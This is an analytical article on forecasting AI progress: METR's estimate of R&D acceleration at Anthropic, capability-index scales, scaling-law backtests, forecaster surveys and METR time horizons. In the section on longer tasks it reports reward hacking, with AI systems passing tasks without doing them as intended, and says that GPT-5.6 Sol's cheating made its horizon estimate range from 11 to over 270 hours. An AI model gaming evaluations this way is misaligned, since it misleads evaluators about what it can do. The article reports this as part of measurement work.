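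With a false-alarm rate of 38 percent, even a method that never missed a real acceleration would provide weak evidence. A flag would multiply the odds of a real acceleration by at most 1/0.38, or 2.6, so a forecaster who started at 50 percent would move to at most 72 percent. The historical ratio of 1.95 fell just short of the threshold of 2 that Ho and colleagues had set, so it doesn't count as an acceleration by their rule, though the difference between 1.95 and 2 is unimportant.

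The better evidence for a change in 2024 comes from other analyses, including Korenblit's break point and Epoch's comparison of four capability measures. Ho and colleagues calculate that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by a factor of about 1.75. These findings support one another, but less than independent experiments would, because they cover many of the same AI systems and a change in the kinds of tests researchers write could affect several measures at once.

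### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The second claim concerns a single company, Anthropic. METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, examining internal data and conducting about 15 interviews. They published their findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

Anthropic has its own version of Epoch's index, called AECI. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, says AECI covers about 300 AI systems and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few scores link these benchmarks to Epoch's public data, so the two indices' numbers aren't directly comparable. Anthropic also looks for acceleration by fitting two lines and comparing their slopes.

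METR used scores on this index to estimate a 1.9-fold speed-up since October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). After also considering the other evidence it saw, METR judges that the speed-up is about twofold, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

The confidence interval doesn't cover every reasonable analysis. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's alternative choices gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including all developers' systems gave 1.4. If METR or Anthropic picked October 2025 because the scores seemed to speed up then, the interval is also too narrow, as it is for any break chosen by searching the data.

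The next table shows what these ratios mean for forecasting a capability level that would have been two years away at the old pace.

| Analysis | Speed-up | Months to reach the level |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of METR's alternatives | 1.1 | 22 |
| All developers included | 1.4 | 17 |
| Central estimate | 1.9 | 13 |
| Highest of METR's alternatives | 2.9 | 8 |

Infobae reports that the technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given a ratio of 1.7, and that METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer systems that Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three of these, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October. All three fall at the end of the series, where a point has the most influence on a fitted slope.

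The unreleased systems also bear on whether the pace has changed. Zvi writes that someone who saw only Anthropic's public systems could argue that there was one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. Such a jump can look like acceleration. Suppose that progress is steady except for one jump, worth six months of normal progress, halfway through a year. A straight line fitted to that year alone would be 75 percent steeper than the normal trend, and a forecaster who extended it would wrongly assume faster growth. In Zvi's view, the unreleased systems rule out this explanation because their capabilities continue to rise quickly after Mythos.

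METR cautions that earlier growth may have been unusually slow, which would inflate the speed-up ratio. If the normal pace were 25 percent above the one METR used for comparison, the speed-up would be 1.5 instead of 1.9, but Anthropic's current pace would be the same. A forecaster who extends the current slope therefore doesn't need to know the normal pace, but one who expects a return to it does. METR's result is in some tension with Epoch's, because METR's comparison period begins in March 2024, just as Epoch's index begins its faster stretch. Both can be right if Anthropic improved slowly while the industry's frontier moved quickly.

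Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR's caveat about easily checked tasks refers to tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Developers can train AI systems on large numbers of such tasks, so progress on them could speed up while progress on less clearly defined work does not.

### The evidence outsiders cannot check

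Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

The public version summarizes the data but omits the detailed description. Zvi quotes a list that includes scores for internal systems, measures of algorithmic efficiency, training compute in various areas, headcount, staff surveys, and spending on AI agents. Outsiders can read the estimate of 1.9 and its interval, but they can't refit the line, try another break date, or check the redacted analysis of bottlenecks.

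In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement for the evidence that mattered most.

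An earlier report shows how wording can affect the meaning of a result near a threshold. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just under 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's systems as of 15 July were low, but says it is plausible that those systems had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

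### Why public and internal series can disagree

A company's internal scores may show acceleration while a public index rises steadily, even if both are measured correctly. One reason is that the delay between training and release can change. If every system comes out two months after training, the public index is two months late but has the right slope. If the delay instead grows from one month to four during a year of steady progress, the index spreads 12 months of progress over 15 months, and its slope is 20 percent too low.

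Mixing the two kinds of dates causes the opposite error. If analysts date an old system by its release, two months after its training ended, and a new one by the end of its training, 12 months of progress appear to take 10, and the slope is 20 percent too high. Any series that includes both released and unreleased systems needs a consistent rule for dates.

A frontier series includes only systems that set a record, so it also depends on how many systems are competing. If each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 units, the higher score of two equally capable systems will be about 0.06 units too high on average, and the highest of ten will be about 0.15 units too high. Going from two systems to ten would raise the frontier by about 0.1 units, or two months of progress at 0.55 units a year, even if the systems were no more capable.

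A series for a single company can also speed up because that company is catching up with others. METR's ratio is lower, at 1.4, when it includes all developers, and METR offers two other explanations for this. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how good its systems were, or its systems may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' are.

Conversely, a total can accelerate even though none of its parts do. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example from revenue. Combined revenue at the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew by a factor of 3.2 in 2024, 4.7 in 2025 and an annualized 8 in 2026. But OpenAI had been growing by a factor of 3 to 4 a year and Anthropic by about 10. As Anthropic's share rose, the total's growth rate moved towards Anthropic's. A capability frontier can likewise accelerate when a faster-improving developer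 takes the lead.

Finally, the indices contain different benchmarks. If coding improves faster than mathematics for a year, an index with many coding benchmarks will accelerate more than one with many mathematics benchmarks. Averaging the two results would hide which skills improved faster.

### A scale without equal units

Two indices could give different results on acceleration even with the same systems, dates and benchmarks, because no known scale of AI capability has equal units. A rise from 20 to 30 degrees Celsius is the same increase in temperature as one from 30 to 40, but nobody has shown that a rise from 1.6 to 2.1 on Ho and colleagues' scale is the same improvement as one from 2.1 to 2.6.

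Those gaps count as equal because the equation uses the same S-shaped curve for every benchmark's scores, changing only its position and slope. Other curves can fit the scores about as well and would space the systems differently. Similarly, psychologists scale IQ tests so that scores follow a bell curve, but this doesn't show that 15 points mean the same gain in intelligence everywhere on the scale.

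The table shows one made-up trend on three scales. The trend starts at GPT-4's score and rises by exactly 0.55 units a year. The third column gives the WinoGrande score that Ho and colleagues' equation predicts, and the fourth gives the time horizon from their conversion formula.

| Years elapsed | Capability index | WinoGrande score | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 83% | 4 minutes |
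| 1 | 2.15 | 90% | 29 minutes |
| 2 | 2.70 | 94% | 3.6 hours |
| 3 | 3.25 | 96% | 28 hours |

The three columns describe the same systems in the same order, but progress is steady on the index, slows down on WinoGrande, and speeds up enormously in hours. The time horizon has a natural unit, but equal numbers of hours need not be equal amounts of capability. If they were, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 at 5.3 hours to Opus 4.6 at 12 hours would be a bigger advance than all previous progress in AI. Taking logarithms gives a more plausible picture, although equal multiples of hours need not be equal steps in capability either, as the flat stretch in METR's tasks showed.

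Rescaling also changes the size of the 2024 acceleration. On the original scale, the pace roughly doubled between the two years before the break and the 16 months after it. If the frontier was at 1.7 when the break occurred, the pace more than tripled when we square every score, but rose by only about 20 percent when we take the logarithm of every score. Anthropic's ratio of 1.9 depends just as much on its scale, and so does the claim that the company made two years of progress in one.

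The choice of curve may not matter much. One critic of these scales found that replacing every ECI score with its rank changes the results little, with a correlation of about 0.97 between the two. He was more concerned that researchers write new benchmarks to separate the AI systems available at the time. If real progress slowed, and each new benchmark spread smaller differences over a wider range of scores, the results could still look like steady growth. The fit can correct for this through the benchmarks' slopes, but only if every benchmark's curve has the assumed S shape.

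### What survives a change of scale

Rescaling a capability index does not change the dates on which systems passed one another, as long as it keeps the systems in the same order. If a developer matched GPT-4 twelve months after its release, the lag is twelve months on every such scale. The time the frontier took to get from one named system's level to another's also stays the same. An analyst can therefore compare how long two developers took to cross the same range of capability without knowing whether a one-point gain represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the index.

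Claims that compare progress across different ranges of an index are more fragile because they depend on the index's scale. Changing the scale can make linear growth exponential, alter the ratio of average slopes before and after a date, or completely remove a gradual acceleration.

A sudden break in the trend is harder to remove by rescaling the index. If g is a smooth rescaling, the new slope at any date is the old slope multiplied by g′(C), the steepness of g at that level of capability. Capability is the same immediately before and after the break, so both slopes are multiplied by the same factor and their ratio doesn't change. Only a rescaling with a sharp bend at exactly the level AI systems had reached on that date would remove the break. However, real data are too sparse and noisy to measure slopes so close to a break, and a sharp break is hard to distinguish from a gradual curve.

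Comparing developers could help distinguish a real acceleration in 2024 from one produced by the scale. If the scale produced it, each developer's scores should start rising faster when its systems reach a particular level, which would happen later for developers that are behind. If the pace of progress really changed, all developers' scores should start rising faster at about the same time, whatever their level. This would be hard to test with the leading companies, because Ho and colleagues' top ten systems are within about 0.2 units of one another, or four to five months of progress. Developers a year or more behind would be more informative.

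A scale doesn't need equal units to be useful for extrapolation, as long as trends on it have been simple and stay simple. But a straight line on one scale can be a curve on another, so choosing a scale amounts to choosing a trend model. If the index rose by 0.55 units a year for the two years up to GPT-5, extending that line gives a score of 4.4 in October 2028. A forecaster who instead squares the scores, draws a straight line through the values at the start and end of those two years, and extends it will get the same level in December 2030. Both forecasters rank every system the same way and agree about when each past level was reached, so more data on past rankings can't help choose between the scales. A backtest could, by showing which scale had predicted later systems better.

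## Benchmark forecasts checked against later results

Before anyone fitted trends to AI agents, machine-learning researchers had argued for judging curves by their predictions. They were studying scaling laws, formulas that relate an AI system's error rate to the amount of data or computing power used to train it. Developers fit such a formula to small training runs and use it to predict the results of large ones. *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai, 2022) showed that the curve that best fits the small runs can predict the large ones poorly.

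### Choosing a curve by its extrapolation error

One of the most common scaling laws is

ε = ε∞ + βx^c

Here ε is the error rate, x is the amount of training data, ε∞ is the error that no amount of data would remove, and the exponent c is negative. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues fitted this formula to an image-recognition system's results on up to 500 million training examples, then tested the formula's predictions for one to two billion. Curves with exponents from −0.24 to −0.40 nearly coincided on the fitted data. An exponent of −0.24 fitted that data best, but −0.40 gave the best predictions. Halving the removable part of the error takes 18 times as much data if the exponent is −0.24, but less than 6 times as much if it is −0.40.

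They then compared four formulas on 92 tasks, fitting each to the lower half of the data range and testing it on the upper half. Their formula has an extra parameter that lets the error rate level off near random guessing when there is little data. It extrapolated best on more than 70 percent of the image tasks. On one translation system, its predictions were off by about 1 percent, while those of a pure power law were off by about 25 percent. But an older formula did better on another translation system and equally well on a set of general language tests.

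*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) later used the same collection of tests to evaluate a formula whose slope can change along the curve. It had the lowest extrapolation error on 75 percent of the language tasks, compared with 10 percent for the next best formula. This is a good argument for allowing breaks in a curve, but a fit can only locate breaks that have left some trace in the data.

These tests are easier than forecasting AI progress. They extrapolate by a factor of two and have dozens of separate curves to test. Anyone who doubts the best-performing formula can also train another system to check it, whereas someone forecasting from release dates has to wait for new systems to come out.

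### Six routes to a benchmark score

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, the February 2025 paper whose backtest appeared above, applied this kind of test to forecasts of AI agents. It compares six ways to predict a benchmark score. Each starts from either an AI system's release date or the logarithm of its training computation, then predicts the score directly, through a composite of other benchmark scores, or through an Elo rating, which is calculated from people's votes on pairs of answers.

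The direct routes fit an S-curve:

s = σ(a + bx)

Here s is the benchmark score and x is the date or the logarithm of computation. The other routes first fit a straight line for the intermediate score z, then an S-curve from z to the benchmark:

z = a + bx

s = σ(c + dz)

Substituting one equation into the other gives s = σ(c + da + dbx), which is again an S-curve in x, so going through an intermediate score doesn't change the shape of the trend. It does allow the forecast to use more data, because many AI systems have Elo ratings and the straight line can be fitted to a long record even if few systems have been tested on the benchmark itself. For RE-Bench, METR supplied scores for only eight frontier systems. The method also assumes that a given Elo rating will correspond to the same benchmark score in future.

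The backtest used 38 AI systems, and the routes had typical errors between 8.2 and 19.7 percentage points. Some of the test periods lasted only two months, whereas the forecasts that followed extended almost a year ahead. An error in the slope has little effect over two months, so the backtest errors probably understate the uncertainty of the real forecasts.

For those forecasts, the paper used release date to predict Elo rating, then Elo rating to predict benchmark score. It used SWE-bench Verified, the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench and RE-Bench because they test valuable skills over many steps and their solutions are easy to verify. Popularity was also a criterion, which makes results easier to compare but gives developers a reason to tune their systems to the benchmarks.

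The paper forecast that at the start of 2026, AI systems in simple agent software would score 54 percent on SWE-bench Verified and the best agents would score 87 percent. It warned that both forecasts might be too low, because the method did not account for AI systems that gain accuracy by computing for longer before they answer. The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9 percent, so the forecast for the best agents was 6 points too high, which is a good result given the errors in the backtest.

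The 33-point gap between the two forecasts is much larger than the miss. A benchmark score measures an AI system together with the software that lets it read files, run code and try again, and a forecast is testable only if it specifies both. Epoch AI's review of a survey of 2025 forecasts shows that successive record scores can come from quite different set-ups. The survey originally gave 55 percent as the best score on SWE-bench Verified, from Amazon's specialised coding agent, and later updated it to 71.7 percent, from OpenAI's o3.

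The highest achievable score may also have been lower than the S-curve assumes. Epoch cites estimates that 5 to 10 percent of the problems are faulty, and doubts that these faults held scores down to about 80 percent. In February 2026, however, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because AI systems often failed them. At least 59.4 percent of these, or about 82 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions. A system that failed all of them could score at most 84 percent. This limit isn't strict, since Epoch found that 87 percent of the problems had been solved by at least one system, and OpenAI found that some systems had seen problems during training. Still, a curve that rises towards 100 percent will overshoot if the effective maximum is lower, even if the curve's pace of progress is correct.

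### How human forecasters did in 2025

The survey that Epoch reviewed came from the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments. It asked 421 people to predict the best scores at the end of 2025, including scores on all three benchmarks in the February paper. The table compares their median forecasts with a naive forecast that each score would stay at the latest value known around the start of 2025.

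| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Miss | Miss of no-change forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 7 points | 9 points |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 points | 47 points |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 13 points | 48 points |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1 point | 17 points |

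The forecasters beat the naive forecast on every benchmark, but only narrowly on SWE-bench Verified. That comparison depends on what they knew when they answered. Some had worked from the older figure of 55 percent, and a naive forecast based on that figure would have missed by 26 points.

Epoch attributes the low forecasts for Cybench partly to forecasters calling the benchmark hard without extrapolating its trend, and partly to their expecting companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test. The error on SWE-bench Verified was smaller in percentage points, but each point is harder to gain near the top of a benchmark. Measured in log-odds, which make the S-curve a straight line, the median forecast was about half the actual progress on Cybench. For SWE-bench Verified, it was about twice the actual progress from the starting score of 71.7 percent.

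Some of the accuracy shown in the table is also less certain than it looks. The RE-Bench result covers five of the seven tasks and comes from Gemini 3 Pro, and Epoch thinks stronger systems might have scored higher. On FrontierMath, the median forecast was about 30 percent too low among forecasts made before o3 came out and about 10 percent too high among those made afterwards, so the combined forecast was close because these errors cancelled. The 24 percent starting score was OpenAI's own measurement of o3, while Epoch's highest was 18.7 percent. Epoch raised the OSWorld result from 66.3 to 72.6 percent after publishing its review, which doubled the forecasters' error. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025, so scores from the start and end of the year aren't strictly comparable.

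Participants could add ranges that they believed had an 80 percent chance of containing the result. Across the five benchmarks, 81 percent of the 684 ranges contained it, but this is limited evidence of good calibration because the ranges concern only five outcomes. The share varied from 70 percent for Cybench to 87 percent for SWE-bench Verified. For AI companies' revenue, only 58 percent of the ranges contained the result. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

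Forecast accuracy over one year did not settle disagreements about the longer term. People who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 scored slightly worse on the benchmark questions than those who expected this later, but the difference was well within chance (p = 0.39). People who agree on next year's score can still disagree entirely about what it means for the rest of the economy.

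### Forecasts for 2026

The AI Digest recruited its participants mainly through social media and its newsletter, and most of them expected rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has a wider range of views and includes AI scientists, economists and superforecasters, who are people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports the panel's late-2025 forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected a best score of 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed.

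That forecast was too low, but the size of the miss is uncertain. A reader pointed out in the comments that the test set had 15 problems, so 33 percent means five solved problems and 14 percent means about two. The 95 percent confidence interval for a system that solves 5 of 15 runs from 12 to 62 percent. When the panel answered, the four leading systems had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 therefore added only two problems that no AI system had already solved. The institute's earlier work, in which both specialists and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other benchmarks, is better evidence that experts tend to expect too little.

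The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026 that asked the institute's panel how long METR's 80 percent time horizon would be by the end of the year. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes. That was already above the public's median forecast, and the experts' median was only about 10 percent higher.

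The experts' median forecast of 3.4 hours for the end of December matches an extrapolation from 1.5 hours on 20 April using METR's long-run doubling time of seven months. A four-month doubling time gives 6.4 hours. The median expert therefore forecast as if the seven-month trend would continue, though METR had already reported faster doubling for systems released since 2023.

The panel's longer-range forecast implies a sharp slowdown. The median expert gave an even chance that the 80 percent horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. Going from 3.4 to 8 hours takes 1.2 doublings, which over at least three years means a doubling time of about two and a half years. Superforecasters gave an earlier date, 2028. The medians for the two questions may come from different people, but a forecaster who holds both views would have to explain why progress would slow that much.

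### Building a backtest from a short series

The surveys show results for only one or two years. A backtest can show how the same method would have done at many earlier dates. The analyst fits the trend to the data up to a cut-off date, forecasts each later step in the data, then moves the cut-off forward one step and repeats. Scoring each forecast distance separately is useful because a method that does well one quarter ahead may do badly four quarters ahead.

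Each score should also be compared with that of a naive forecast. For a benchmark, the naive forecast can be that the result won't change. If the quantity has been rising for years, a stricter choice is to assume it will keep rising at the average pace of the last few steps. A method whose errors are as large as the naive forecast's has added nothing, even if those errors are small.

Suppose an analyst has 12 quarterly values of a capability score and fits each trend to the latest four changes. Seven cut-off dates leave at least one later value to predict, and together they give 28 forecasts across all distances. But all 28 draw on the same 11 quarterly changes. Four of the forecasts are for four quarters ahead, and each of these shares three of its four quarters with the next. Because any two of these four periods overlap, the analyst has, in effect, one test of a forecast a year ahead.

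Simulation can account for the overlap between forecasts. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) generated many artificial datasets of the same size as their real one and ran the whole backtest on each. The spread of the results shows how much the average error would vary by chance when forecasts overlap. This keeps an analyst from treating 28 forecasts as 28 independent trials, but it can't add the information that independent trials would provide.

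A series that contains only record-setting AI systems has a further problem. If no system sets a record for two quarters, the series stays flat and then jumps, so the analyst sees one event instead of three measurements. Record scores are also biased upward, which makes forecasts look too low when they are checked against a record and too high when they start from one.

The backtest should also use the data as they stood at the cut-off. METR revised recent time horizons when it moved to TH1.1 in January 2026, and again when it issued a correction in March. Backtesting a forecast from late 2025 with the 2026 values therefore uses information that nobody had when the forecast was made. If earlier versions of the data are no longer available, the analyst can at least repeat the test with all horizons shifted by the size of known revisions.

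Testing several forecasting methods gives limited reassurance, because their errors can be correlated. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares cost forecasts based on the date alone with forecasts based on cumulative production, and finds that the two methods usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts. Predictions of AI scores from release date and from training computation could also fail together, because training computation has risen over time.

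### Turning past errors into an interval

Forecasters can also use backtest errors in place of the fit's own error bars. If a fifth of past one-year-ahead forecasts missed by more than a factor of two, a factor of two either way is a reasonable 80 percent interval for the next one, whatever the fitted curve's standard error. This interval includes the error from using a wrong curve, provided the curve goes wrong about as badly in future as it did before. A single AI series is too short to estimate such errors for long-range forecasts, so the forecaster has to use errors from other series.

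Farmer and Lafond worked out how to do this for the costs of 53 technologies, among them transistors, solar panels and chemicals. They treat the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

Each year, y changes by an average amount μ plus a random shock n_t with standard deviation K. In this random walk, each year starts from the previous year's value, so shocks accumulate, whereas on a fitted straight line a bad year has no effect on later values.

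The forecaster estimates μ as the average of the last m changes and extends it τ steps ahead. The forecast error has two parts. The accumulated shocks have variance K²τ. The estimate of μ has variance K²/m, and since the forecaster multiplies it by τ, it contributes K²τ²/m. The total is

K²(τ + τ²/m)

With eight steps of history, the standard deviation of the error is 1.1K one step ahead, 2.4K four steps ahead and 4K eight steps ahead. Accumulated shocks contribute more to the error than the misestimated pace does until the forecast looks as far ahead as the history goes back, after which the misestimated pace contributes more.

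Dividing each forecast error by K√(τ + τ²/m) puts errors from different technologies on a common scale. Because K is estimated from m changes, the scaled errors should follow a Student-t distribution. Farmer and Lafond tested this on 6,391 forecasts, most of them overlapping, each made from only five yearly changes and reaching up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the forecast horizon as predicted, but the mean squared error was about twice what the formula gives. They traced the excess to positive correlation between shocks in successive years, and a version of the formula that allows for this correlation matched the errors well.

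Farmer and Lafond did not model changes of trend explicitly, but their dataset contains several, so the measured errors reflect them. They gave a 5 percent chance that the price of solar panels in 2030 would be at least as high as in 2013, even though the cost had been falling by about 10 percent a year.

### An interval for month-long tasks

A forecaster in February 2026 could have applied the formula to METR's time horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours, 3.8 doublings short of a working month. If the forecaster used a doubling time of four months, or 0.75 doublings a quarter, estimated from eight quarters of history, the central date for reaching a working month would be 5.1 quarters away, in May 2027.

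The size of the quarterly shocks, K, has to be estimated from recent systems. Claude Opus 4.5 came three and a half months after GPT-5 and was 0.6 doublings ahead of it. Opus 4.6 added another 1.2 doublings in less than two and a half months. These uneven steps, together with the gain from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5, imply that K is about 0.5 doublings, though three steps are very few to estimate it from.

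An 80 percent interval extends 1.415 standard deviations either way under a Student-t distribution with seven degrees of freedom. The early end of the interval for the crossing date is where the upper edge of the forecast band reaches 3.8 doublings, and the late end is where the lower edge does. Both solve

(3.8 − 0.75τ)² = 1.415² · 0.5² · (τ + τ²/8)

The solutions are 3.1 and 9.3 quarters, which correspond to November 2026 and June 2028. The table shows how the interval depends on which sources of error the forecaster includes.

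| Errors included | 80% interval for the crossing date |
|---|---|
| Error in the estimated pace only | January 2027 to December 2027 |
| Also accumulated shocks | November 2026 to June 2028 |
| Also correlation between shocks, as in technology costs | October 2026 to January 2029 |
| The same, with shocks half as large again | August 2026 to October 2031 |

The interval is longer on the late side than the early side because a slow pace takes longer to cover the same distance, and the band widens in the meantime. For a working year of 2,000 hours, the assumptions in the third row give a central date of July 2028 and an interval from July 2027 to April 2031.

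The last row has some support in Farmer and Lafond's data, where technologies that improve faster also have larger shocks. The standard deviation of a year's shock was about half of the average yearly improvement for transistors, and more than 80 percent of it for computer memory and DNA sequencing. In the example, this ratio is a third. METR's series may be smoother than the cost of transistors, or one year of frontier systems may be too short to show how irregular progress can be. Raising the ratio to that of transistors moves the late end of the range by almost three years.

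We can also test the formula on a forecast from a year earlier. Extrapolating from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 with METR's 207-day doubling time gives a forecast for Opus 4.6 that was 1.9 doublings too low. With six years of history and the same shocks and correlation, the formula gives an 80 percent interval of 1.8 doublings either way and a 90 percent interval of 2.3. Opus 4.6 would have fallen just outside the 80 percent interval. The check is rough because the size of the shocks comes partly from Opus 4.6 itself, but it suggests that a forecaster using these intervals would have been less surprised than one who relied on the uncertainty in the slope.

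Using other technologies' forecast errors for AI introduces a bias. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs showed no significant improvement over the full record. They ran that test on the same years they then forecast, so the sample excludes technologies whose progress stopped too early for the full record to show a significant trend. Even among the remaining 53, progress more than 11 years ahead tended to be slower than forecast. Applying these errors to AI assumes that it belongs with the technologies that kept improving, so the late end of the interval should probably be later than the errors imply.

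## The same trend on longer tasks and real research work

The forecast above for month-long tasks starts from METR's measurement of Claude Opus 4.6. By spring 2026, METR could no longer measure the best AI systems precisely because they failed too few of the tasks in TH1.1. METR then built longer tasks, on which horizons grew about as fast as before. OpenAI and Google published success rates for work their own researchers had given to AI agents. The horizons in this workplace data are much shorter than METR's and may also be growing more slowly.

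### How TH1.1 ran out of hard tasks

When an ordinary benchmark becomes too easy, scores bunch up near the maximum. METR's scale has no maximum. Instead, the confidence interval widens dramatically, because the suite has no tasks longer than about 30 hours to show where the system would start to fail (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate, then 14.5 hours, to 8 or 20. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, already described the suite as nearly saturated.

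The next system, Claude Mythos Preview, had an estimated horizon of "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. That interval lies inside the one for Opus 4.6. Both systems attempted the same tasks, so the evidence that Mythos is better is stronger than the overlap suggests, but how much better is unclear. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR's chart ended with Mythos in May 2026. Some analysts have since used capability indices to estimate horizons. Benjamin Todd, for example, used Anthropic's internal index to estimate a horizon of 30 to 40 hours for the best available systems.

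Cheating made the next measurement even less certain. METR runs each task six times and looks for reward hacks, where an AI system passes without doing the task as intended. Software and staff flag suspicious runs, and several reviewers decide whether to change the score. In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the cheating. METR considered none of these figures robust. The highest is 4.6 doublings above the lowest. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, month-long tasks would be 14 months away on the first estimate, 4 months away on the second, and already within GPT-5.6 Sol's ability on the third.

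### What a lower bound does to the slope

A forecaster who plots "at least 16 hours" as exactly 16 hours will underestimate growth. Suppose six systems come out four months apart, with true horizons of 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 hours. If the forecaster plots the last two as 16, a least-squares line through the logarithms gives a doubling time of 6.4 months instead of 4 and predicts month-long tasks a year too late.

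Leaving out the systems above the limit would give the right slope in this example because the points have no scatter. With real, scattered measurements, it would discard high readings and keep low ones from the same period, which also flattens the line.

Censored regression is better because it uses only the information that the horizon exceeds the limit. If a trend predicts a horizon of m doublings above one hour, with scatter s, the probability of a result above 16 hours is

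1 − Φ((4 − m)/s)

where 4 is log₂ 16 and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With s at half a doubling, the probability is 2 percent for a trend that predicts 8 hours, 98 percent for one that predicts 32 hours, and almost 100 percent for one that predicts 1,000 hours. The lower bound is therefore strong evidence against slow growth but can't distinguish fast growth from absurdly fast growth. If every new system is above the limit, only the older systems can constrain how steep the trend might be.

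The interval for Mythos is wide enough by itself to allow very different forecasts. A line can be drawn from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 60 minutes in February 2025, to Mythos, which METR evaluated in March 2026. If Mythos is at 8.5 hours, the doubling time is 4.2 months and the line reaches month-long tasks in September 2027. If it is at 55 hours, the doubling time is 2.2 months and the line reaches them in July 2026. A trend fitted to many systems would change much less with the value for Mythos, but it would still depend on how the analyst treats the newest points.

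### METR's longer tasks

Kinniment and colleagues published METR's results on the newer tasks, TH2, on 20 November 2026. METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes coverage in MIT Technology Review. The new doubling time is about 3.6 months.

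That figure lies between METR's TH1.1 estimates of 131 days for systems released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. It also nearly matches the older suite's estimate of 109 days for systems released since 2024. A forecaster who had been using a four-month doubling time and started from Opus 4.6 would move the date for month-long tasks forward by only about six weeks.

The lengths of the new tasks are harder to establish than those of the old ones. Lee reports that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. METR typically collected about four attempts per task for TH1.1. With four attempts each, 50 such tasks would cost at least $1.6 million, and many of the programmers would have to leave their jobs to take part. Nguyen and Fithian note that even in TH1.1, METR relied on an expert's estimate of the length for 29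 percent of the tasks.

Long tasks must also be single pieces of work. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could solve them in parallel. A better example is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem. Such tasks are hard to write, and it's hard to guess how long they take without doing them.

As on TH1.1, errors that grow with task length would distort the doubling time. If estimators stretched the scale by 20 percent, tasks ten doublings apart in true length would appear twelve doublings apart, and a true doubling time of 4.3 months would look like 3.6 months. That would be enough to explain the difference between the new figure and METR's TH1.1 estimate for systems since 2023.

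### A new test or a refit

The update is partly a new test of the old trend, because AI systems released after May 2026 could have fallen below the line. On tasks with checkable answers they did not, which is evidence against the kind of slowdown that several forecasters had predicted for 2026.

But the 3.6-month figure is also partly a refit, because METR kept its definition of a time horizon, extended its own collection of tasks, and decided how long the new ones were. If the new tasks favour the same skills as the old ones, the two trends will match even if AI systems have not improved equally at other work. Kinniment and colleagues also report a second index, MCI, but if it uses the same tasks, it can't reveal a problem with them.

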